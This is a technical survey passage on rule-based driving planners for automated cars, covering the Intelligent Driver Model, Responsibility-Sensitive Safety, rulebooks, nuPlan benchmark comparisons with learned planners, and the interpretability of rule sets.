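The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) dates from 2000 and still controls much of the reactive traffic in simulators. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to study motorway jams. It sets a car's acceleration as

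$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is its desired speed, $s$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ is how much faster the car is going than that vehicle. The desired gap $s^*$ depends on the minimum gap $s_0$, the headway $T$, the maximum acceleration $a$ and the comfortable braking rate $b$. The car accelerates less as it nears its desired speed, and brakes when the gap is too small.

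Take the car from the earlier example, which is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind a lorry doing 10 m/s. Suppose its desired speed is 20 m/s, its headway 1.5 s, its minimum gap 2 m, its maximum acceleration 1 m/s² and its comfortable braking 1.5 m/s². Then

$$s^* = 2 + 15 \times 1.5 + \frac{15 \times 5}{2\sqrt{1 \times 1.5}} = 2 + 22.5 + 30.6 = 55.1\ \text{m}$$

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 1 - \left(\frac{15}{20}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{55.1}{30}\right)^2 = 1 - 0.32 - 3.38 = -2.7\ \text{m/s}^2$$

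The car brakes at 2.7 m/s². If the lorry sped up to 15 m/s, the desired gap would fall to 24.5 m and the acceleration would be almost zero, so the car would follow the lorry. With no lorry, it would accelerate at 0.68 m/s².

Braking at 2.7 m/s² is harder than the situation requires. Steady braking at just under 1 m/s² would bring the car down to the lorry's speed with 17 m between them, which is the desired gap at 10 m/s. Treiber and colleagues designed the formula to overreact in this way. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle, the formula makes it brake gently at first if there is plenty of room, and harder than necessary if there isn't, to bring the situation under control early. In both cases the braking then moves towards the comfortable rate.

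### What the formula captures and misses

Every setting in the formula corresponds to something a driver might recognise, such as a preferred speed or following distance. The formula also reproduces how drivers behave in large numbers. Treiber and colleagues simulated identical cars on stretches of German motorway up to 13 km long, using only data on the traffic entering and leaving each stretch. They reproduced the kinds of congestion recorded on those roads, including stop-and-go waves, by changing only the headway setting.

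The formula describes individual drivers less well. Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, point out that it ignores every vehicle except the one ahead. It always gives the same answer in the same situation, whereas people vary, and users often just pick its settings. It also has no reaction time and assumes perfect knowledge of the gap.

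*nuPlan-R* compares IDM traffic with replayed recordings of traffic in a simulator. Replayed traffic scored 0.99 on a measure of how varied the vehicles' movements were, and IDM traffic scored 0.84. IDM vehicles never left the road, but they collided with the tested car more often than replayed vehicles did (2.3% against 1.5%), because they responded late to anything that wasn't directly in front of them.

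Researchers have filled many of these gaps with extensions. MOBIL adds lane changes, and the Enhanced IDM stops the car from braking too hard when someone cuts in. Another extension adds a cooperation setting for merging that runs from 0 to 1, where a driver at 1 slows down to let others in and a driver at 0 ignores them until they have merged.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept the formula, so the rule is still readable, but learned its settings from recordings instead of guessing them. Their program starts with many random combinations of settings, predicts a driver's next position with each one, and keeps mostly those that predicted well. Repeating this gives a range of plausible settings for each driver, including how erratically they behave.

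### Manoeuvres as a state machine

A formula for following a lorry will never decide to overtake it. The traditional way to program that decision is a state machine. The car is always in one of a fixed number of states, each with its own instructions, and it changes state when a written condition becomes true. A simple version for changing lane might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| State | What the car does | Conditions for leaving |
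|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | Follows the vehicle ahead | Stuck 3 m/s below desired speed for 5 s: look for a gap |
| Look for a gap | Signals and matches the speed of the next lane | Gap safe for 1 s: move across. No gap after 15 s: keep lane |
| Move across | Steers into the next lane | Centred in the new lane: keep lane. Another vehicle enters the gap: return |
| Return | Steers back | Centred in the old lane: keep lane |

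This works until the car meets a situation the designer didn't think of. Suppose the car is halfway through a lane change when a vehicle from the far lane heads for the same gap, and a motorcyclist has filled the space the car just left. Neither continuing nor returning is safe, so the designer has to add a state in which the car holds its position between the lanes and slows down.

Four states have 12 possible switches between them, because each can lead to three others. A fifth state brings the total to 20, and the designer has to decide which of the new switches to allow and when. A circumstance that affects every state doubles the number of states. If the car should behave differently near its exit, in roadworks and when an ambulance is behind it, four states become 32. Edging out past the parked van to see if the oncoming driver yields would also need its own states.

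Programmers can write fewer switches between behaviours by using an arbitration graph, as *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) does for driving. Each behaviour has its own conditions for when it applies, and an arbitrator chooses among those that currently apply, for example by taking the one with the highest priority. A new behaviour then needs a place in the priority order but no separate switch from every other behaviour. Someone still has to foresee that the behaviour will be needed. When no other behaviour applies, the car makes an emergency stop, which is a poor response if it is halfway between two motorway lanes.

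### Deriving a safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is more about conditions that a program can check than about how to drive, as Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. It does not list manoeuvres, and any planner, learned or hand-written, can work within its conditions.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought test driving could never prove a car safe enough. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and wanted automated cars to be a thousand times better. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of test driving, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

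"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" starts with five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. It expresses the first rule mathematically by calculating how much room a car needs in the worst reasonable case.

Suppose the vehicle ahead is travelling at $v_f$ and brakes as hard as anyone could expect, at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. It stops after

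$$\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

The car behind is travelling at $v_r$ and takes $\rho$ seconds to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during that time, so it covers $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, a rate it can be relied on to achieve, until it stops. The gap at the start has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

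$$d_{\text{min}} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the final positions is enough because the car behind brakes more gently. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

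If the car behind the lorry has a response time of 0.5 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking is 4 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the lorry, the safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 6.25 = 33.5 m. The actual gap is 30 m, so this counts as dangerous. After its response time, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again, which takes about half a second. Braking at the 2.7 m/s² from the Intelligent Driver Model would break this rule.

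RSS has a separate formula for cars driving towards each other, which adds both stopping distances and assumes that the car on the wrong side of the road brakes harder. On the street with the van, both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. If the automated car has crossed the centre line and can brake at 4 m/s², and the oncoming driver brakes at 3 m/s², they need about 46 m between them.

### What the proof guarantees

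Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always responds this way never runs into the vehicle ahead. A collision could happen only after the gap became unsafe, and braking from that moment always stops the car in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of the same result for movement along the lane, and a way to turn the proved model into code without losing the guarantee.

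The proof depends on its assumptions. If the lorry brakes harder than 8 m/s² or rolls backwards, or if the sensors misjudge the gap, the car may hit the lorry. RSS is designed to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but it can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car hemmed in on all sides can't stop others from driving into it.

More cautious assumptions quickly make the safe distance impractical. At 30 m/s behind a vehicle going at the same speed, the settings above give a safe distance of 79 m, or a headway of 2.6 s. If the designer assumed that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, the distance would be 135 m. By comparison, German authorities suggested a headway of 1.8 s at the time of the IDM study. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the settings, because doing so means deciding what drivers may expect of each other. The KIT researchers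 checked recorded lane changes against the RSS formulas and found that people often choose smaller margins.

### Rulebooks: deciding which rule to break

A car that never crosses the centre line may never get past the van. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) assume that a car will sometimes have to break a rule and should break the right one. They developed rulebooks at the company nuTonomy, whose cars used about 15 rules at the time.

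In a rulebook, a rule is a function $r$ that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero (full compliance) or more. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by how much the car exceeded it. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still slows down as much as possible when it can't avoid a collision.

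The rulebook also ranks the rules by priority, but may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ violates less. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, the rulebook leaves the choice open, so it defines only a partial order on outcomes.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. Trajectory *a* hits the obstacle, and *b* squeezes past it within the lane. Trajectories *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary to leave more room, and *d* is the longest route. A score of 1 is a violation.

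| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep clear of the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the path short | shortest | second | third | longest |

Suppose blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest, with no ranking between staying in lane and keeping clear. Then *a* is the worst choice, and *c* is better than *d* because it is shorter. But *b* stays in lane and *c* keeps clear, so neither ranks above the other under the rulebook.

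If the designer ranks staying in lane above keeping clear, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past. Swapping those two rules changes the order to *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line. When Censi and colleagues ran both rulebooks in nuTonomy's planner with a stationary vehicle in the lane, the planned paths changed in the same way.

Adding the missing ranking is one of three operations called refinements. A designer can also merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule at the bottom. The paper proves that none of them reverses a preference the rulebook already expresses. A government could therefore fix the few rankings that matter most, and manufacturers could fill in the rest without contradicting them. The car could also learn some details from local drivers, such as how much room to leave beside a parked car, because the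 safety rules would still rank higher.

Strict priorities can produce odd behaviour. Suppose the car should leave 1 m beside the van, but can leave only 95 cm if it stays in its lane. If clearance ranks above staying in the lane, the car crosses the centre line to gain 5 cm. A person would weigh the extra clearance against crossing the line. A designer can imitate that by combining the rules into a weighted sum, but then has to choose the weights, which are harder to justify in public than a ranking.

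Some rankings are also morally contentious. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane, too late to avoid a collision. With all collisions ranked equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that left more distance to slow down. With at-fault collisions ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. A rulebook at least makes such choices visible to others, and Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make them alone.

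### A rule-based planner beats the learned ones

By 2023 most research on planning had turned to learning, and researchers usually compared learned planners only with each other. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, brought back the Intelligent Driver Model and built a planner called PDM-Closed around it. It repeats these steps as it drives:

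1. It follows the centre line of a route through the lane map, and predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction.
2. It uses the IDM to produce 15 candidate trajectories, with five desired speeds from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, each at the centre line and 1 m to either side of it.
3. It simulates each candidate for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.
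4. It picks the candidate with the highest score, or brakes hard if even that one is likely to crash within two seconds.

Dauner and colleagues tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, where scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
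| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 50 | 54 | 86 |

Even the plain IDM beat the best learned planner in closed loop. The ranking was almost reversed in open loop, which scores planners on how closely they match recorded human drives, so the best closed-loop planners were among the least human-like by this measure. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line and the car's own recent movement, with no information about other vehicles.

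The team won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 others with a hybrid that used PDM-Closed for the first two seconds of each plan and a learned correction for the rest. The correction raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but didn't change how the car drove, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds.

PDM-Closed had some advantages that it wouldn't have on a road. It received a detailed map and perfect information about other vehicles. In reactive traffic, those vehicles also followed the IDM. Its scoring closely resembles nuPlan's, so it was partly choosing whichever trajectory would do best in the test. This last advantage can't explain why the plain IDM, which doesn't score trajectories, did so well.

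### Stuck behind a parked car

PDM-Closed can't change lanes. If a van blocks half the lane and moving over by 1 m isn't enough to get past, all 15 candidate trajectories either hit it or stop behind it. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include such problems. PDM-Closed scored 42, still the highest of any planner tested. It got past a parked car in only one of ten overtaking scenes, the one with no oncoming traffic. When pedestrians stepped into the road, it did worse than the plain IDM because it looked only two seconds ahead when choosing a speed. *SAH-Drive* (2025) also shows it stopping permanently behind roadworks and crashed cars.

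Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, argue that these failures come from PDM-Closed's design and not from rules as such. They say that many scenes researchers call hard only require a lane change. Their rule-based planner, RAD, searches for a new route at every step and considers neighbouring lanes, including the oncoming one. It favours trajectories that end nearer the destination. When it detects that the car is stuck, it temporarily reduces the penalties for driving on the wrong side or leaving the permitted area.

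RAD reportedly outperformed earlier rule-based planners on two difficult test sets, interPlan and Test14-hard. But each of its fixes deals with a problem someone had already noticed, like the extra states in a state machine. RAD also takes some of its candidate trajectories from recorded human driving, so it isn't entirely hand-written. Ghosh and colleagues think more rules probably won't help in scenes that depend on social norms or have an unclear right of way, so they add a language model.

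### Where rule-based planners stand in 2026

Learned planners have caught up with rule-based ones on ordinary nuPlan scenes. In 2025, Apple's self-play policy, GIGAFLOW, outscored the rule-based planner PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. *CaRL* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning, was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both reactive and non-reactive traffic. Planners that combine learning with rules now score highest, such as Mosaic, which runs PDM-Closed alongside a partly learned planner called FlowDrive*.

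Hand-written planners have also improved. For *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods. The best of them on nuPlan generates many smooth trajectories around the route and picks the best-ranked one that avoids a collision. It appears in the table as the lattice planner. Diffusion Planner, also in the table, is a learned planner that refines random noise into a trajectory. A dash means the sources contain no score.

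| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Lattice planner | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 | – | – |
| CaRL, best version | Learned | 93.9 | 93.1 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Both | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
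| Mosaic | Both | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

The lattice planner's lead over PDM-Closed on Test14-hard is less impressive than it looks, because that set was built from scenes that were hard for PDM-Closed. Differences of a point or two on Val14 don't mean much either. Le Large and colleagues examined Mosaic's 16 remaining at-fault collisions and found that no planner could have avoided ten of them. In some of those ten, the scene began with the car about to crash.

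Tests of Mosaic also separate what rules and learning contribute. Mosaic rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, and brakes at 8 m/s² if both planners' proposals fail this check. Removing the check raised at-fault collisions from 16 to 40. With the check in place, PDM-Closed alone had 17 and FlowDrive* alone had 15, so combining the planners made no real difference to safety. Combining them did improve the overall score, because each planner could handle scenes that the other could not. On interPlan, PDM-Closed scored about 62 in dense traffic and FlowDrive* scored 39. In scenes where pedestrians stepped out, PDM-Closed scored 54 and FlowDrive* scored 78. There were only ten scenes of each type, so these gaps are rough.

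Rules alone still do well in dangerous scenes. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested planners in simulated encounters that were likely to end in a collision. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 0.644 out of 1, compared with 0.616 for PLUTO, which combines learning with rules, and 0.373 for Diffusion Planner. Diffusion Planner made more progress but was much less safe.

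### Rules with imperfect perception

In all these nuPlan results, the planner is given the exact position of everything around it. Look also tested the sixteen textbook planners with the perception of UniAD, the end-to-end system, in a simulator that renders realistic camera images. Only the planner changed between tests, and none of the sixteen received a detailed map. Nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own learned planner. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, up from 32.0 with UniAD's planner and close to the 44.9 of the strongest learned model on the same scenes.

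The improvement was largest with stationary and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner. Some of this improvement may not carry over to the road, since the simulator doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. On nuPlan, which does penalise this, the same planner scored only 81.6 on Val14 with replayed traffic.

When another driver steered straight at the car being tested, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's own planner, because it relied on UniAD's predictions of where other cars would go. Those predictions didn't include a driver turning towards the car.

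## Interpretability and the number of rules

Hand-written rules can score well in tests, and people can also read them. If a car crosses the centre line and hits someone, an investigator can look up the rule that allowed it to cross, whereas a neural network contains no such rule. But a car that can drive anywhere may need so many rules that people can't understand them.

### What "interpretable" means

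Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. Three of the properties that Lipton distinguishes matter most for driving:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can take its inputs and settings and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
- A model is *decomposable* if every input, setting and calculation has a meaning that a person can put into words.
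- A *post-hoc explanation* gives a reason for a decision after the model has made it, and need not describe how the model works.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by simulatability and decomposability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "simulatability" slightly differently, to mean how much an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do with new inputs. This is a demanding test because an explanation can sound convincing without helping anyone make those predictions.

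### A network, a risk field and a rule set

A cloned network of any useful size isn't simulatable. The largest imitation model that Baniodeh and colleagues trained had 118 million parameters. At one second per parameter, a person would need almost four years to work out a single prediction. The policy in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* has only 650,000 parameters, but a person would still need about a week to work out one of the ten decisions the car makes each second.

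Such a network is decomposable only at its inputs and outputs. The inputs, such as speeds and distances, and the probabilities it gives to each action have clear meanings, but the weights in between don't. Engineers therefore rely mostly on post-hoc explanations. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image where a small change would affect the output most. Lipton warns that such a map describes only one input, and that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

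The Driver's Risk Field is much more decomposable. Each of the six parameters that set its shape has a plain meaning. Two of them control how much steering widens the field on the inside and outside of a bend. Kolekar and colleagues made the outer value larger, so their car cuts corners. With equal values it would follow the centre line, and with a larger inner value it would run wide.

Calculating the risk field by hand would still take a long time. At 10 m/s the field is 35 m long, so a strip 10 m wide with a grid point every half metre has about 1,400 points, and the program repeats the sum for each steering angle it tries. But because the total risk is a sum, a program can report exactly how much came from the parked van and how much from the oncoming car. This post-hoc explanation can't misdescribe the calculation, because the amounts it reports are part of that calculation.

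A short rule set has all three properties. Anyone can check Tesla's five conditions for a rolling stop, and the condition that failed explains why the car stopped. However, conditions such as "no relevant moving cars" depend on perception software, which usually consists of neural networks. The rules explain how the car responded to its description of the scene, but not how the software produced that description.

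By these standards, human drivers are not very interpretable. Nobody can trace the calculations in a driver's brain, so people offer only post-hoc explanations. Lipton notes that people may not make decisions the way they explain them. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), stresses that passengers' trust should match what a car can do. A plausible but false explanation could make passengers trust the car too much.

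### The argument from endless variety

The case against rules has four steps:

1. People can easily grasp a few rules.
2. Situations on the road vary endlessly.
3. A car that can drive anywhere therefore needs many rules.
4. People can't easily grasp many rules.

If all four are right, a rule-based model can be easy to understand or able to drive anywhere, but not both.

Kolekar and colleagues make a related argument about combining separate models for bends, overtaking, following and other situations. The designer would have to identify every situation in advance, and the car would drive badly whenever it switched models at the wrong moment or met a situation the designer had not identified. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a person could not work out a model's decision by thought alone if the model had a very large number of simple rules.

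### How hard people find rules

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how hard people find different kinds of rule sets. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed their screening. The rules described what an alien liked to eat or which medicine it needed, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. They had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would change the answer.

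In the experiment on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each extra line added about one second to people's response time. In another experiment, each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Neither change clearly affected how often people answered correctly. Questions about what would happen if one fact changed were harder. In the experiment on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions, and people made more mistakes on them.

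These results only partly support the idea that a few rules are easy to grasp. The people in the analysis did well, but more than half of the recruits had failed the screening. Lage and colleagues think many of them were rushing to get paid. The results also suggest that a short set of rules full of special terms can take longer to use than a longer set in ordinary words. Driving rules contain many such terms, including "right of way", "safe gap" and "relevant vehicle".

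Participants in the experiment saw at most ten lines of ordinary rules. If each line kept adding one second, checking a decision against 700 rules would take about 12 minutes, which is far too slow for a passenger but acceptable for a crash investigator. This estimate is optimistic because participants could scan for the line that applied, whereas several driving rules often apply at once and conflict.

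An investigator explaining one crash may not need to read all the rules. Lipton distinguishes a model's total size from the work needed to reach one decision. A decision tree that sorts situations into 1,024 cases with yes-or-no questions can reach any one of them in ten questions. Similarly, someone explaining what a car did at a junction can ignore every rule about dust storms. A large number of rules is a bigger problem for a regulator approving the car, because checking that it will never do anything dangerous means considering all the rules and the ways they combine.

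Shorter rules aren't always more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), people judged longer rules more plausible on two datasets. Finding a rule plausible is different from being able to use it, but a designer who cuts conditions to make a rule clearer may also make it less believable.

### How many rules driving needs

Situations on the road vary endlessly, but one formula can cover many of them, so a car doesn't need endless rules. The formula for a safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers every combination of speeds, and the Driver's Risk Field handles bends, parked cars and slower vehicles with one set of equations. Most of what these formulas leave out is convention, such as keeping to one side of the road, which someone has to write down or a program has to learn.

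Driving manuals give a rough idea of how many driving rules there are. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas used a program to extract 709 if–then rules from the manuals of 13 US states and three Australian states. The program searched for sentences with words such as "if" and "because", and later for terms such as "crosswalk", then turned each sentence into a rule.

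The total of 709 rules is much less reliable than it looks. Only about 170 were usable without manual repair. Some have nothing to do with controlling a car, such as a warning that the punishment for a hit-and-run is severe. A 2023 version of *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, by Ortiz, Gilpin and Cardenas, reported 278 rules and excluded a similar number as irrelevant. No driver has to follow all 709, because they come from different places. California's manual contributed the most, with 90.

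The program also missed many rules, including those in diagrams. It found 57 rules in New York's manual but only 19 in Ohio's, partly because Ohio often writes rules as lists of exceptions. The manuals also leave out much that drivers are assumed to know but a car would need rules for, such as how to judge whether a gap is big enough.

### Why the counts aren't comparable

| Model or source | Count | What the count covers | What it leaves out |
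|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's Risk Field | 6 | Parameters for the field's shape | Costs of objects and lanes, risk limit, desired speed |
| GIGAFLOW | 9 | Terms in the reward | The trained network, random disturbances in training |
| Motional's rulebook | 14 | Driving rules | Priorities, thresholds, the software that proposes trajectories |
| Driving manuals | 709 | Sentences turned into if–then rules | Rules in diagrams and lists, unstated judgement |
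| Self-play with human data | 650,000 | Network parameters | The reward, the recordings of human drivers |

The six numbers in the Driver's Risk Field only shape the field. A designer must also set a cost for every kind of object and add the imaginary barriers for red lights, so having only six numbers doesn't make the model a hundred times simpler than a driving manual.

The table mixes what a person must write with what a person must read to predict what the car will do. For a rulebook these are the same. GIGAFLOW's designers wrote nine reward terms. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* criticises these terms because each needed individual tuning. But the terms only describe what the designers rewarded, so predicting the car's behaviour requires examining the trained network. The self-play policy with human data is a more extreme case, because its reward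 has just three possible values while its network has 650,000 parameters.

A single rule can also take much more work to apply than its wording suggests. "Yield to vehicles" is one rule in Motional's rulebook, but a program that applies it must determine who has the right of way and whether the other driver had to change course. Sisask and colleagues could not automate this kind of judgement.

Even for ordinary rule sets, length is only one measure of complexity. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists several others, including the number of conditions in the longest rule, the number of different attributes the rules use, and how much the rules overlap.

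### Exceptions and conflicts

In Ohio's manual, one of the rules that the program could not read tells drivers to keep to the right half of the road, with five exceptions. The exceptions cover passing another vehicle, roads with three or more marked lanes, one-way roads, instructions from police or traffic signals, and obstructions that force a driver to the left. The whole provision could count as one rule or six. Deleting the exception for obstructions would shorten the rulebook, but a car would then never get past a parked van that blocked its half of the road.

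Exceptions make a rule harder to read because the reader has to check that none of them applies. If–then–else lists have the same problem, since each rule takes effect only if none of the earlier ones did. *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites a study in which people interpreted separate if–then rules faster and more accurately than if–then–else lists.

Conflicts between rules add another difficulty. With $n$ rules, there are

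$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might conflict. That is 91 pairs for 14 rules, about 4,000 for California's 90 and about 251,000 for all 709. A designer can settle every pair at once by ranking the rules from top to bottom, so the list itself may stay short. But each rule's position then affects its relation to all the others. Censi and colleagues therefore call adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom "potentially destructive".

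### The Reasonable Crowd

The best evidence on how well a short, readable set of rules matches people's judgement comes from Motional, the driverless-car company that took over nuTonomy's work. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues created 92 traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them. They showed 65 people pairs of videos of the same scenario and asked which showed the more reasonable driving. The participants, who all said they had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, compared 1,682 pairs and gave 40,560 answers, about 24 for each pair.

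Subject-matter experts wrote the 14 rules and ranked them without seeing the answers. Roughly in order of priority, the rules require the car to:

- avoid hitting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, then avoid hitting vehicles
- stay on the road
- keep clear of pedestrians, both on and off the road
- slow down visibly for a vulnerable road user in its path
- yield to vehicles that have the right of way
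- drive on the correct side of the road
- keep clear of parked cars and of vehicles to the right, to the left and in front
- obey the speed limit and stay in lane

The rulebook compares two drives by the most important rule each one broke. The drive whose broken rule ranks lower in importance is better. If both broke the same rule, the drive with the smaller violation is better.

The experts left some pairs of rules unranked, so the rulebook could not rank 118 of the 1,682 pairs of videos. Most of these were choices between driving too close to a vehicle on the left and driving too close to one on the right. On the other pairs, the rulebook agreed with the crowd 78.9% of the time. Helou and colleagues filled the gaps with a small decision tree, at most four questions deep, and compared the completed rulebook with models trained on the crowd's answers. All the models used the same 14 violation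 scores, and the researchers tested the trained ones on scenarios not used in training.

| Model | All pairs | Crowd split 60–40 or closer | More than 90% of the crowd agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

Logistic regression adds up the violations with learned weights. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, which makes it hard to interpret. It outperformed the rulebook by about four percentage points, so on this data the readable model gave up fairly little performance. The differences among the other three models are too small to mean much, because each figure varied by about three points between tests.

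Among people who judged at least ten pairs, the median agreement with the crowd's verdict was 84.1%. The rulebook with the decision tree agreed with the verdict less often than 76% of these people did, and the random forest less often than 61%. The comparison slightly favours the people, because their own answers helped decide the verdict.

More than 90% of the crowd agreed on 763 of the pairs, yet the rulebook with the decision tree got about 100 of even these wrong. In one such pair, the car drifted slightly onto the wrong side of the road in one drive and passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in the other. All 14 people who saw the pair preferred the slight drift. The rulebook ranked the close pass higher because keeping to the correct side has a higher priority.

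Another pair of videos shows a difference between the models that the accuracy figures leave out. In one video the car hit a pedestrian, and in the other it hit a vehicle. Of 34 people, 29 considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable, and the rulebook gave the same ranking. The random forest and logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. A regulator can rule out that error in the rulebook by reading the first two rules, but can find it in the random forest only by testing the right case.

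Being able to read the rules also helped the researchers correct them. The crowd's answers suggested that the distance requirement for pedestrians on the pavement was too strict, and that the required distance from pedestrians in the road should increase more with speed. They also showed that the rulebook needed rules on comfort and on giving way at pedestrian crossings.

Helou and colleagues call their rulebook by far the most interpretable of the models, but they did not test whether people could predict its choices. Predicting them might be difficult, because the average drive broke four of the 14 rules and only about 4% of drives broke none. Violations were this common because the researchers had chosen scenarios that forced trade-offs.

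The study also can't show that 14 rules are enough for driving. Its scenarios used two simple maps in sunny weather, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car. Judging a finished drive is easier than planning one, too. Helou and colleagues expect writing the priorities by hand to become difficult in a wider range of conditions, and they want to use data to help.

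### Ten rules for motorway driving

If people can't write enough good rules, a program might learn them. In *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Sharifi and Fallah (2023) used inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program produced ten rules for motorway driving.

It describes traffic by dividing the space around the car into eight sectors. Each may contain a vehicle, which may be faster than the car, slower or about the same speed. One of the resulting rules makes a move to the right unsafe if there is a vehicle on the right or no lane there. Three others control speed:

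- If there is no vehicle in front, drive at the desired speed.
- If there is a vehicle in front at a safe distance, match its speed.
- If there is a slower vehicle in front at an unsafe distance, brake.

Sharifi and Fallah tested the rules in simulation on 2.1 km of German motorway, with 50 drives in each direction. They compared the rules with a neural network they had trained on more than 160,000 examples of what drivers did on the same kind of road.

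| | Rules | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, direction used for training the network | 0 | 6 |
| Collisions, opposite direction | 0 | 8 |
| Lane changes, both directions | 78 | 7 |
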